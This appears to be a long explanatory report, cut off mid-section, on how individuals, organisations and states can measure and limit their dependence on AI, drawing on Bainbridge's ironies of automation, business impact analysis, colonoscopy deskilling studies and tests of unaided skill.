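# How individuals, societies and states can limit their dependence on AI

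## What dependence on AI is and how it turns into lock-in

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems draft documents, write software, answer customers and read medical scans, and many organisations have begun to arrange their work around them. Such a system can break down, its provider can withdraw it, or its users can stop trusting it. How much harm this does depends mostly on whether somebody can still do the work another way. Engineers and psychologists studied this problem in factories and aircraft long before the current generation of AI, and many of their findings also apply to offices and hospitals.

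Reliance on AI means letting it do part of a job while still being able to do that job without it. Dependence means no longer being able to do the job to an acceptable standard without AI. Dependence becomes lock-in when reversing it would take too long or cost too much, even if the people affected want to.

A hospital that buys software to mark suspicious areas on scans may at first only rely on it. Its radiologists, the doctors who interpret the images, read every scan themselves and then look at the marks, so an outage only slows them down. Some years later the software does the first reading, the radiologists see only the scans it flags, and the hospital has taken on more patients with fewer radiologists. The hospital is now dependent, because an outage leaves most of the day's scans unread. It could still go back by hiring radiologists and accepting fewer patients. It is locked in once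 the experienced radiologists have retired, no juniors have been trained to replace them, and the image archive works only through the supplier's software. Even if the director wants to go back, doing so would then take years.

Some of this has already happened. *AI Didn't Replace the Radiologist. It Replaced the Junior One* (Gong, Li and Liu, 2026) describes how iKang, a Chinese chain of preventive medicine clinics that interprets 7–8 million images a year, gave the first round of reading to AI and reduced its number of radiologists. The head of New York City's public hospitals has argued for letting AI read images without a radiologist, who would give a second opinion only on abnormal ones, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace radiologists with AI*. But AI does not automatically lead to fewer radiologists. Gong and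 colleagues also cite the Mayo Clinic, which enlarged its radiology staff by 55% in a decade, and Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) notes that the number of radiologists in the US as a whole has grown.

The test for dependence is unaided performance, meaning how well people do the task, and how much of it they can do, with the AI system switched off. A radiology department whose radiologists are all as skilled as ever may still be dependent, because there are too few of them to handle the workload without AI.

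Over-reliance is different from dependence. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) uses the term for accepting AI output without adequate checking, and places the erosion of people's capability at a later stage, after long use. A team can check every output carefully and still have no way of working without the tool.

### How far use has gone

Gallup's running poll, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least occasionally in August 2026, with 32% using it a few times a week or more and 16% daily. The total was 21% in mid-2023, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026). Daily use is 44% in technology, 29% in finance and 8–17% in most other industries. Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists. Reality is far more complicated* (2026) reports that around 30% of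 US radiologists used AI routinely in 2025.

Estimates of how many firms use AI differ widely, partly because some weight firms by employment. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of US firms used AI in some business function around the turn of 2026, or 32% when weighted by employment. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared the Bureau's 18% with an employment-weighted 78% from a different survey of firms, also for late 2025. Weighting explains only part of that gap, since the Bureau's own weighted figure is less than half of 78%. Presumably the surveys also differ in whom they ask and how. Larger firms are much more likely to use AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, calculated from the Bureau's data that 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI by early October 2026, against 23.3% of firms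 with one to four. (The Bureau broadened its question in November 2025, so earlier, lower figures are not comparable.) In the European Union, almost 20% of businesses use AI, according to Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026). National figures for 2025 ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025).

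These figures measure use, which may be shallow. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. About 69% of the firms used AI, but the executives averaged only 1.5 hours a week with it, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years. A firm whose headcount and productivity haven't changed because of AI can probably stop using it without much harm. So most current use looks like reliance, the stage at which dependence is easier to limit.

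That average can hide a single function that has gone much further, as image reading has at iKang. The Census Bureau has begun to collect data closer to the level of single functions, through a supplement that covers 15 of them, described in *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (Grundy and Breaux, 2026). The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, did ask small firms about losing access. Among those using AI, 78% said that limits on access would slow their growth, which is much less severe than a function stopping, according to Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026).

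### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic account of how people lose the ability to take over from automated systems. It discusses control rooms in process plants, with some examples from cockpits. A designer who considers the human operator unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator is left to check that the automation works and to take over when it doesn't. Bainbridge argues that automation removes the practice the operator needs to do both.

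She first argued that manual skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may have become an inexperienced one. An experienced operator brings a process to a new target level smoothly and in few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it swing around the target. Operators are also asked to take over when something is already wrong, which is when the work needs more skill than usual.

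Knowledge also fades without use. People retrieve what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves only by acting and seeing the result, so classroom teaching without practice is not enough. Bainbridge therefore worried that the automated plants of her day, monitored by former manual operators, were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Manual operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who suddenly has to take over from an automated system has no time to do this.

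Monitoring is no easier. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms help, but somebody has to notice when they fail. Worse, the operator must judge whether the computer is doing the job well, when the designer installed it because it does the job better than the operator. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates the point that unskilled monitors would not know what they were looking at and would be useless if they had to take over.

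A good record of reliability is therefore no reason to stop training people. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. She recommended that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator where that is impossible. Some operators seem to have felt the need for practice themselves. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night because the staff would otherwise switch the process to manual.

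This is more an argument than a set of measurements. The studies of manual skill she cites compare experienced operators with inexperienced ones and do not follow the same people as their skill fades. Direct measurements of professionals who use AI are recent and include a study of colonoscopy. The parallel with a control room is also imperfect, because a hospital usually has hours to rearrange its work while a plant operator may have seconds. Not knowing the current state of the work therefore matters less in a hospital, but fading skills and a lack of skilled newcomers matter just as much.

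How much practice radiologists lose depends on how the hospital divides the work between them and the software. Those who read each scan before seeing the software's marks keep practising, while those who see only flagged scans get little practice with normal images and none with the abnormal ones the software missed.

### Two routes to lock-in

On the human route, people stop practising a skill and gradually lose it, which is called deskilling. Newcomers never acquire the skill because the software now handles the simple cases they would have learned on. Managers then rewrite procedures around the tool. In the hospital, they might put only one radiologist on the night rota, or promise results within four hours when nobody could meet that deadline without it.

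Frimpong (2026) argues in *AI Debris* that these changes outlast the system that caused them, because workflows and performance expectations adapt to the AI and make it hard to revert to earlier methods. Switching the system off, he argues, does not by itself restore human judgement. The mechanism is plausible, but his cases give it little direct support. One is a recruiting tool that Amazon developed from 2014 to 2017 and abandoned because it was biased against women. No independently verified account exists of how Amazon's recruiters worked afterwards, and Frimpong acknowledges that any lasting effect there is an inference. The other is the Dutch tax authority's fraud-detection algorithm. A parliamentary inquiry examined that case, but the record shows wronged families and slow compensation rather than lost skill.

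What turns dependence into lock-in on this route is the training lag, the time between starting to train someone and being able to rely on that person. For a radiologist it is years. A single hospital can get round it by hiring from its neighbours. If the neighbours have followed the same path, there is nobody to hire. (Some writers go further and call the loss of skill irreversible, which is a much stronger claim.)

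The supply route to lock-in requires no loss of skill, because data, contracts and workflows tie the user to one provider. The hospital's past results are stored in the supplier's format, its contract has years to run, and its staff have tested and tuned this one product for their scanners. Each tie is modest, but to leave, the hospital would have to undo all of them at once while still treating patients.

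A buyer may also have fewer suppliers than it thinks if it gets many developers' products through one platform. Bayer's Blackford platform offered hospitals more than 150 applications from over 60 developers, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Major shake-up looms for AI platform sector*. In September 2025 Bayer announced that it was leaving the business (Pennic, 2025, *Bayer Exits Radiology AI Market, Discontinuing Calantic and Blackford*). That one decision affected hospitals' route to every application on the platform, although Bayer undertook to fulfil existing contracts.

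A customer can be tied to a jurisdiction as well as to a firm. If the supplier, the model's developer and the cloud company that runs the model all answer to the same foreign government, switching to another supplier in that country does not change the customer's exposure to that government. According to Eurostat, 85% of large EU businesses already bought cloud services in 2025.

The two routes need separate remedies. A second AI supplier frees the hospital from the first but does not keep its radiologists skilled, and even skilled radiologists cannot read scans they cannot open.

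### How AI becomes unusable, and for how long

Frimpong lists reasons why organisations lose or give up AI systems, including vendor withdrawal, regulatory action, public backlash, a notable incident and a reassessment of costs. Technical failure and attack are also reasons. The durations below are order-of-magnitude estimates, inferred from what has to happen before normal work can resume.

| Event | Likely duration | What ends it |
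|---|---|---|
| Outage | Hours, sometimes days | The provider restores the service |
| Withdrawal by the provider | Permanent for that product; months to replace it | The user installs and tests a substitute |
| Order of a government | Days to indefinite | The government lifts the order, or the user finds a supplier beyond its reach |
| Change of price or terms | Lasting; months to escape | The user pays, renegotiates or moves |
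| Silent error | Unknown until someone notices, then days to months | Someone finds the fault, corrects it and reviews past output |
| Compromise by an attacker | Days to months | Specialists establish that the system is clean |

A fallback is the people, tools and procedures that keep a function going when its usual AI system is unavailable. The kind of fallback needed depends partly on how long the outage lasts. The hospital can get through a day with overtime and postponed appointments, but to get through a winter it needs enough radiologists or a working substitute. The fallback also depends on the tolerable outage, which is the longest interruption the function's users can bear without serious harm. That is minutes for a suspected stroke and may be weeks for a routine screening image.

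Advance notice of an interruption matters nearly as much as its duration. A provider that honours its contracts gives customers time to prepare. A government order may give them none, and customers can lose models as well as platforms, as the withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026 showed.

When an AI system makes silent errors, it still appears to work, so nobody has a reason to start the fallback. Keeping a doctor in the process does not reliably catch these errors. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) describes an experiment in which inaccurate diagnostic advice made physicians less accurate at interpreting chest X-rays, whether they believed the advice came from an AI system or a human expert. Bainbridge described a related danger in industrial plants, where automatic control can compensate for a developing fault and so hide it until it is beyond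 control. She wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. An attacker who compromises a system can also keep the compromise hidden.

### Who stands to lose, and who can act

For an individual, the question is which skill they could lose and what they can do themselves to keep it. A radiologist can choose to read each scan before looking at the software's marks, though this takes more time.

For a society, the question is which services would stop or shrink without AI, and which employers, professional bodies and regulators can keep people able to run them. Organisations count as part of society here because they hold most of its fallback capacity. That capacity can be smaller than it looks. Liu and colleagues warn that a team may seem well coordinated while every difficult case ends up with the same specialist.

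A state has to consider what access to AI a foreign company or government could cut off, and what access it can secure by law, by purchase or by building its own capacity. A hospital can negotiate a longer notice period with its supplier, but it has no say in the export rules of the supplier's home country.

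## Finding where AI is relied on and deciding which abilities to keep

Anyone who wants to limit dependence on AI first has to find it. They can do this with a dependence inventory, which lists what a person or organisation does, which AI systems each activity needs, and what would happen without them. Most of the method already exists in business impact analysis, which continuity planners have long used, and in a similar process that UK financial regulators require of banks and insurers. Both need additions before they work for AI.

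### Business impact analysis and impact tolerances

In a business impact analysis, planners estimate how much harm an interruption would do, and how soon. The contingency planning guide from NIST, the US standards agency, sets out three steps. Planners first identify the processes that a computer system supports and estimate how long each could stop. They then list what they would need to restart them, such as staff, equipment and records, and finally decide what to restore first. An example table in the guide allows 72 hours without processing invoices, 36 without answering inquiries and 30 without preparing reports.

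The target time for repairing a system normally has to be shorter than the longest stoppage the organisation can tolerate, because staff still have to clear the backlog after the repair.

This version of the analysis starts with a computer system and identifies the processes that use it. For AI, the planner has to start with a function and identify the systems it depends on, because starting with known systems would miss any that nobody has listed. US agencies already start with the function when planning for their most essential functions, which they must be able to resume within 12 hours.

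The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms, also starts from the service. Its *SYSC 15A Operational resilience* requires a firm to identify its important business services and set an impact tolerance for each. The FCA's *Operational resilience* (2026) defines an impact tolerance as the maximum tolerable level of disruption, beyond which clients could suffer intolerable harm or the financial system could be at risk. The tolerance should account for times of peak demand. The firm must document the people, processes, technology, facilities and information behind each service, and should understand what its suppliers contribute. It must test whether it can stay within the tolerance in a "severe but plausible" disruption, and review all this at least once a year.

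An impact tolerance is broader than a tolerable outage because it can count customers or payments as well as hours. But most firms counted only time and gave little justification for their limits, according to the FCA's *Operational resilience*, a set of observations from before the rules took full effect in March 2025. Some firms had left services off the list because they expected competitors to serve their customers during an outage. The FCA told them not to exclude a service on one factor alone. The assumption that competitors can step in is especially weak with AI, because they may use the same provider.

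According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, UK regulators do not plan separate AI rules for finance, because they believe existing rules, including these, already apply. The FCA reports good progress under the regime, though it bases this on firms' self-assessments.

### The procedure, worked through for a benefits office

Take a town's benefits office with ten caseworkers. All the numbers in this example are invented.

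The manager begins by listing functions, meaning work that somebody would miss if it stopped. She lists four: deciding new claims, checking the monthly payments before they go out, reviewing old claims for fraud, and writing up interviews. If she had asked her staff which AI tools they used, they would have named the transcription app but probably missed the payment check, which is part of software the office has had for years.

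Next she traces each function to the AI behind it. She asks the staff, reads contracts and update notes, and asks each supplier which models its product uses, who runs them, and what the product does when a model doesn't respond. She learns that an update added an AI check to the payment software, and that the check and the claims system depend on the same AI provider.

Then she asks what would happen after an hour, a day and a month without AI. The office receives 400 new claims a week, and with AI each caseworker decides 40. She thinks each could decide 15 without it, so the ten of them could decide 150 a week. Losing AI for an hour would barely matter, but the office would be 50 claims behind after a day and 1,000 behind after four weeks.

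She uses this to set a tolerable outage of ten days. She judges that some households will start to miss their rent once 500 claims are waiting. The office would reach that point in two weeks, or in ten days in January, when 500 claims arrive each week. She also notices that the office would need overtime to clear the backlog after the AI returns, because ten caseworkers deciding 400 claims a week only keep up with new ones.

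Finally she chooses one of four responses for each function.

| Function | Harm if it stops (1–5) | Tolerable outage | Substitutes | Retraining time | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding new claims | 5 | 10 days | Only the caseworkers | 9 months | Keep the human skill |
| Checking 12,000 monthly payments | 5 | 2 days | An older rule-based checker | 3 months | Hold a technical backup |
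| Reviewing old claims for fraud | 2 | 3 months | None | 4 months | Suspend the function safely |
| Writing up interviews | 1 | 1 month | Several other products; brief notes | 1 week | Let the skill go |

Retraining people to handle new claims takes nine months, but the office can wait only ten days, so it has to maintain the skill while the AI is still available. The caseworkers can't handle all 400 claims unaided, but if 100 are urgent, they can decide those first and let the others wait, which is a degraded mode. The FCA would have a firm run a degraded service only when that does more good than staying closed until everything works, and here it clearly does.

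Even skilled staff could not check the payments by hand in time. At five minutes each, 12,000 payments would take 1,000 hours, and ten people have about 150 working hours in two days. The office needs other software, and the cheapest option is the rule-based checker that the AI replaced, if it still exists.

To suspend fraud reviews safely, the manager has to decide beforehand what happens to unfinished cases. If she keeps paying those claimants, the office may overpay some people for three months, but stopping their payments until the reviews resume would make a minor outage serious. Sometimes a supplier forces a suspension. Los Angeles schools launched a chatbot for pupils and parents in March 2024, but it was off by July because the company behind it was collapsing, according to IT Brew's *What can IT pros do if an AI vendor disappears?*. A service that new is presumably easy to suspend,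 because people still remember how they managed without it.

Adding the scores into a single total would be a mistake. New claims and payment checks both score 5 for harm, but new claims need trained people and payment checks need software.

### What AI adds to the analysis

An organisation may be using a model without knowing it. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic disabled two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all customers, after the US government directed it to suspend foreign nationals' access. National Law Review suggested that companies search for these models in their internal tools, in settings that refer to a model by another name, in their software's rules for switching between models, and in their vendors' services. A company's own backup setting, for example, could send requests to a disabled model.

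According to Shelby's *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), such gaps arise when AI arrives inside a purchased product, or when a project team builds it into a workflow and nobody tells the people who keep the register. Shelby extends the UK method to AI. The extension is a proposal illustrated with three stylised cases, but most of it builds on work that regulated firms already have to do.

Shelby also wants tolerances to cover wrong answers. In his example, a lender's credit model is used on a new kind of customer, and its decisions get worse even though it still scores every application on time. A tolerance measured in hours of downtime would miss this, so the lender should decide in advance how much error counts as failure, and check for it. The benefits office could test its system each month on 50 old claims with known correct decisions, and switch to manual work if it got more than three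 wrong. This is harder to do well with an outside provider's model, which Shelby concedes may change without notice.

The entry for human skill goes out of date most easily, because people can lose a skill while the system is still working. The manager's estimate of 15 claims per caseworker may have been right in the year the AI arrived. If only four of the ten caseworkers can still decide claims unaided two years later, the office can manage 60 a week, which is no longer enough for even the urgent ones. Shelby calls a fallback "fictional" when the organisation has let the manual process deteriorate. Each entry should therefore record when somebody last did the work without AI, although measuring the remaining skill requires a test. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, recommends that organisations periodically reassess their reliance as systems change or grow.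 The FCA's yearly review seems a sensible minimum, with an extra one whenever a supplier adds AI or experienced staff leave.

Sorting the finished inventory by provider also helps. Shelby points out that one provider may support several functions that are not critical individually but would be serious to lose together. A second provider may not help in the first few hours, because it may be down too. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had overlapping outages of two to three hours in early September 2026, according to ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?*.

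### When a skill can safely lapse

Keeping a skill takes time. If each caseworker decided claims without AI for half a day a week, the office would work at well under half its usual speed for a tenth of its working time. No organisation can spare that much time for every skill its staff once had, and practice for an outage that never comes is largely wasted.

People have also let many skills go without regretting it. Few adults who own a calculator can extract a square root by hand, and hardly any are worse off for it. They can spend the time deciding what to calculate and what the answer means. Similarly, a caseworker who no longer types up interviews can pay more attention to the claimant. Someone who wants to preserve every old skill may just be attached to whatever they learned when they were young.

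This argument is probably right for most tasks. Johnny Yu, an analyst at the research firm IDC, told ITPro that AI still usually speeds applications up and is seldom a core part of how they work. If so, most entries in most inventories need little more than a note.

But the calculator is an unusually favourable case. It works without a connection to its maker, many firms sell one, and it gives the same answer every time. A user with a rough idea of the result will notice most mistakes. A model that runs on a provider's computers has few of these advantages, as Anthropic's customers found in June. A caseworker who has never decided a claim will also struggle to tell a sound decision from one that only looks sound, which is Bainbridge's old point about people who monitor machines. An open-weight model, which the office could run on its own computers, would make losing access less likely but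 would not help anyone check the answers.

A skill can safely lapse when people without it can still recognise a bad result, when they can do without the function or use another tool for at least as long as relearning would take, and when no skill worth keeping depends on it. Writing up interviews seems to meet the first two conditions. The caseworker was in the room and can usually see what a summary has left out, other products exist, and relearning takes a week. It may not meet the third, because new caseworkers may learn what matters in a claim by writing up interviews. The manager should find out whether they do before letting the skill lapse, because the loss would only show years later, in people who never learned to decide claims well.

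The promised gain is not automatic either. Most of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed had not yet seen one, and an employer can also use the gain to employ fewer people, as iKang did. If the reason for dropping a skill is that people will learn a better one, the manager should name that skill and schedule time to learn it.

### From one page to a national register

One person can do this exercise on a single page. A freelance bookkeeper might list reconciling accounts, explaining tax returns to clients, building spreadsheets and writing posts to advertise her business. Beside each task she writes which AI tool she uses, what would happen after an hour, a day and a month without it, and when she last did the work alone. She would probably keep the ability to explain a tax return, because clients will call even when the AI isn't working. For the spreadsheets, she could have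 a second AI tool ready. The advertising can wait, and she can forget how to lay out a page by hand. Her backup could also be a person, such as a fellow bookkeeper who would take urgent clients for a week.

A state would start from functions such as paying pensions, dispatching ambulances and clearing goods through customs. For each, it needs to know which organisations do the work, which AI providers they use, which country's laws apply to those providers, how long an outage would be tolerable, and when anyone last tested the fallback. It can't just add up the organisations' own inventories, because their fallbacks overlap. If thirty towns each plan to borrow caseworkers from a neighbour, the state must count those caseworkers only once, and no single town can see the overlap. According to the FCA, UK financial regulators will gather some of this information from 2027, when new rules on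 reporting incidents and third parties take effect. The EU has its own rules on critical technology providers.

### How inventories fail

In 2003 the US Department of Homeland Security tried to list the physical assets that the country most needed to protect. It judged possible targets by the consequences of an attack and picked 160. It later asked the states for entries and, to be comprehensive, included everything they sent. According to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Progress in Developing the National Asset Database* (2006), by January 2006 the list had 77,069 entries, including 1,305 casinos and 4,055 malls and other shops, and the department had not ranked them by importance. New Hampshire Public Radio (2006) reported that Indiana had over 8,500 entries, 50% more than New York, and that the inspector general attributed the difference to a lack of guidance.

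The department replied that it had never meant the database as a list of critical assets, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006). But the inspector general found that the database could not yet support spending decisions. Common criteria for harm and a limit on how many entries each state could put in the top rank would have helped. The states also had to fill in 17 fields for each asset, and only 2 of 56 states and territories met the deadline, which is a reason to keep the number of columns small.

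Inventories of tools fail in another way, by recording what AI is used for but not how hard it would be to do without. US federal agencies must list their uses of AI every year under *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) from OMB, the White House budget office. The form covers the problem that the AI is meant to solve, the vendor and the data, but not how long the agency could manage without it or whether staff could do the work by hand. The closest it comes is a question about a "fail-safe" for high-impact uses. Agencies may also report twenty common uses collectively, including drafting documents and generating code, which are skills that many staff could lose at once. Because the inventory was designed for oversight, an official who wants to measure dependence with it will have to add columns. Agencies already struggle to fill in the existing ones. The GAO,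 the audit office of the US Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 agencies' inventories for 2022.

An inventory of AI can easily leave out the AI in suppliers' products. The federal reporting guidance covers AI embedded in other systems, but the definition in OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) excludes common commercial products that contain AI, such as word processors. An agency that built its inventory from purchases under that definition would miss them. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA findings from multi-firm review on operational resilience* (2026) reports that the FCA's March 2026 review found that UK financial firms often map technology but neglect the rest, including weaknesses at their suppliers.

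Some of those firms also claimed they could recover from any scenario, without evidence that they had tested severe ones. The benefits office would be doing the same if it wrote "caseworkers decide claims by hand" in its inventory without ever having switched the AI off for a day to check that they could.

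## Testing what people can still do without AI

To find out what people can do without an AI system, someone has to watch them work without it. Their results with the system on are a poor guide, because good software can make up for a decline in their skills. The best-known evidence comes from Polish hospital doctors, and the dispute about it shows how hard lost skill is to measure.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

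In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared this rate before and after four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen. From late 2021, the date of the examination determined whether the software was on, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the change, to give the doctors time to get used to the software.

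The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. The main comparison covers 1,443 examinations done without AI. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of those done in the three months before the software arrived (226 of 795) and 22.4% of those done in the three months after (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for the patients' age and sex hardly changed the estimate.

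With the software on, the rate was 25.3%, higher than the 22.4% on days without it but lower than the 28.4% from before its introduction. The drop from 28.4% to 25.3% was not statistically significant after adjustment. A manager who compared only the days with and without AI would have concluded that the software was helping, and missed that both rates were below the earlier one. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of such software in the same way, if the doctors in the comparison group had also been using it. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this is hard to support without checking the design of each trial.

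The fall was also uneven. The detection rate of the five women among the endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while that of the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. The five women account for about two-thirds of the missing detections. They had started well above the others, and an unusually good three months tends to be followed by more ordinary ones, so their rate might have fallen anyway. Budzyń and colleagues mention this possibility for the two centres that started with the highest rates. The endoscopists found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as often as before.

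### Objections, replies and later studies

Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed to the increased workload. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between two periods of equal length, and tired or hurried doctors may find less. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from the waiting list. They accept that this could have affected the result.

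Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, thinks the patient groups probably still differed in some ways after the adjustments, and finds it unclear whether all the later patients without AI were randomly assigned to that group. The study also has no data on how long the doctors took to withdraw the camera, which is when they inspect the bowel.

Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* reports that Osmani doubted whether such experienced doctors could lose skill in three months. The analysed data contain only about 39 AI-assisted examinations per doctor, though the doctors also used the software in some examinations that the analysis left out. Budzyń and colleagues treat the short period as a strength, arguing that the skills of such experienced doctors would hardly change in that time for reasons unrelated to AI. But the same argument makes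 it hard to believe that the doctors forgot how to recognise adenomas.

Budzyń and colleagues favour an explanation closer to a change of habit. They assume that people who come to rely on the software grow less motivated and less focused when they have to decide without it. If so, patients are still worse off on days without AI, but the doctors have not lost a skill through disuse, and the effect might disappear quickly.

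Three of the study's researchers described it as a way to generate hypotheses and asked for trials to test whether the effect is real. They were replying to letters from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*) and others.

One such trial has since appeared. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they gave it up. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between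 patients, that final share was not really different from the first.

This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a decline. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors still allows a fall to roughly 23%, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors also got no measurable benefit from the software, so perhaps they never came to rely on it.

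Pedersen and colleagues suggest the effect may be temporary. They tested doctors who had stopped using AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. A Japanese study led by Okumura makes that explanation less convincing, because its 53 endoscopists also worked both with and without AI. The study covered 4,712 colonoscopies over three years. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), endoscopists who started with detection rates of 25% or more kept improving in examinations without AI, and the others showed no significant change. However, neither study had a comparison group that never used AI, so ordinary improvement over the years could have hidden some loss.

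Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that doctors in the Japanese data found invasive cancer in 1.8% of examinations without AI but only 0.7% with it. They suggested that the software may draw attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. Okumura's group answered in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that the numbers were small (31 cancers against 16) and the lesions large, so the patients had probably differed. Whoever is right, a doctor's overall detection rate can stay up while detection of the most dangerous growths gets worse, so anyone who designs a test has to decide beforehand which mistakes it should measure.

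*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, classes the Polish finding as a "signal", meaning that it suggests a hypothesis but does not establish an effect. That seems fair. The later studies make a large, lasting loss less likely, at least in colonoscopy, but a smaller one remains possible.

### What airline pilots kept and lost

Airlines have used automation for much longer, and *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes two studies of how well their pilots fly by hand. Casner and colleagues (2014) found in a simulator that pilots who rely on cockpit automation had kept their ability to control the aircraft better than the cognitive skills that manual flight requires, such as working out where the aircraft is and what to do next. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected pilots on a precision approach,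 in which the pilot follows instruments down towards the runway. Recent practice was a stronger predictor of how well they flew it by hand than total flight experience or time since flight school.

These findings are compatible. Pilots' skill at handling the aircraft held up better than their ability to think about the flight, but those who had practised less recently still handled it worse. Haslbeck and Hoermann compared pilots with each other, so they could not show that lack of practice caused the difference. Pilots who choose to fly by hand more often may be better at it anyway.

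Gan and Gan also cite a 1998 review of skill retention by Arthur and colleagues, which found that people lose cognitive skills faster than physical ones when they don't use them. This is a problem for offices, because most of the work people now give to AI is cognitive. A caseworker who remembers how to fill in every field of a claim could pass a test that covered only the routine steps, even if he had forgotten which exception applies to a claimant who has just moved in with her parents.

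### Automation bias is a different problem

People who work with an automated system tend to accept its wrong advice and overlook problems it fails to flag, which is called automation bias. It happens while they are using the system, and it affects even people whose unaided skill is intact.

Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

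In another experiment, ten British breast-screening readers examined the same 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for the cancers that the AI had missed was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The readers evidently could find more of these cancers than they did with the software on. Both experiments included far more AI errors than would be normal in a hospital, so the size of the effect in ordinary work is unknown.

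The distinction matters because the two problems call for different remedies. More unaided practice may restore a lost skill, but it will not necessarily stop a skilled person from deferring to the machine. Teaching people about AI may not be enough either. In a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, those who received some deliberately wrong suggestions still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered ones. (The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped a little.)

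Van de Sande and colleagues add that people may move their attention elsewhere. An endoscopist with AI might spend less time scanning each image for growths and more time making sure that the camera sees the whole bowel. They regard this shift as harmless as long as the hospital preserves the skills it needs when the AI is absent or misleading. They recommend auditing performance with and without AI separately.

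### A test with known answers

In all the colonoscopy studies, nobody knows how many of the patients had growths to find, so when a detection rate falls, the doctors may have become worse or the patients may have been healthier. Gan and Gan propose a test that avoids this problem by using cases whose correct answers the examiner already knows. They designed it for people who check work for errors with the help of an automated checker.

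The organisation first specifies the error its staff must catch, how quickly they must catch it, and what information they would still have during an outage. It then collects cases the staff have not seen and has independent experts settle the right answers. The cases should resemble those an outage would bring, which may be the unfamiliar ones that the checker cannot handle. Where real errors are too rare, the examiner plants some in cases known to be sound, as software testers have long done with program code.

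Staff then judge cases with the checker and without it. The examiner records the hit rate, which is the share of faulty cases that they catch, and also the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound cases that they wrongly reject. Both are necessary because someone who rejected everything would catch every error. A formula from signal detection theory, a long-established method for studying how well people tell two things apart, combines them into one score:

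d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 5% becomes −1.645 and 90% becomes 1.282. Someone who cannot tell faulty cases from sound ones rejects both equally often and gets a d′ of 0.

Gan and Gan work through the figures of a simulated organisation with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

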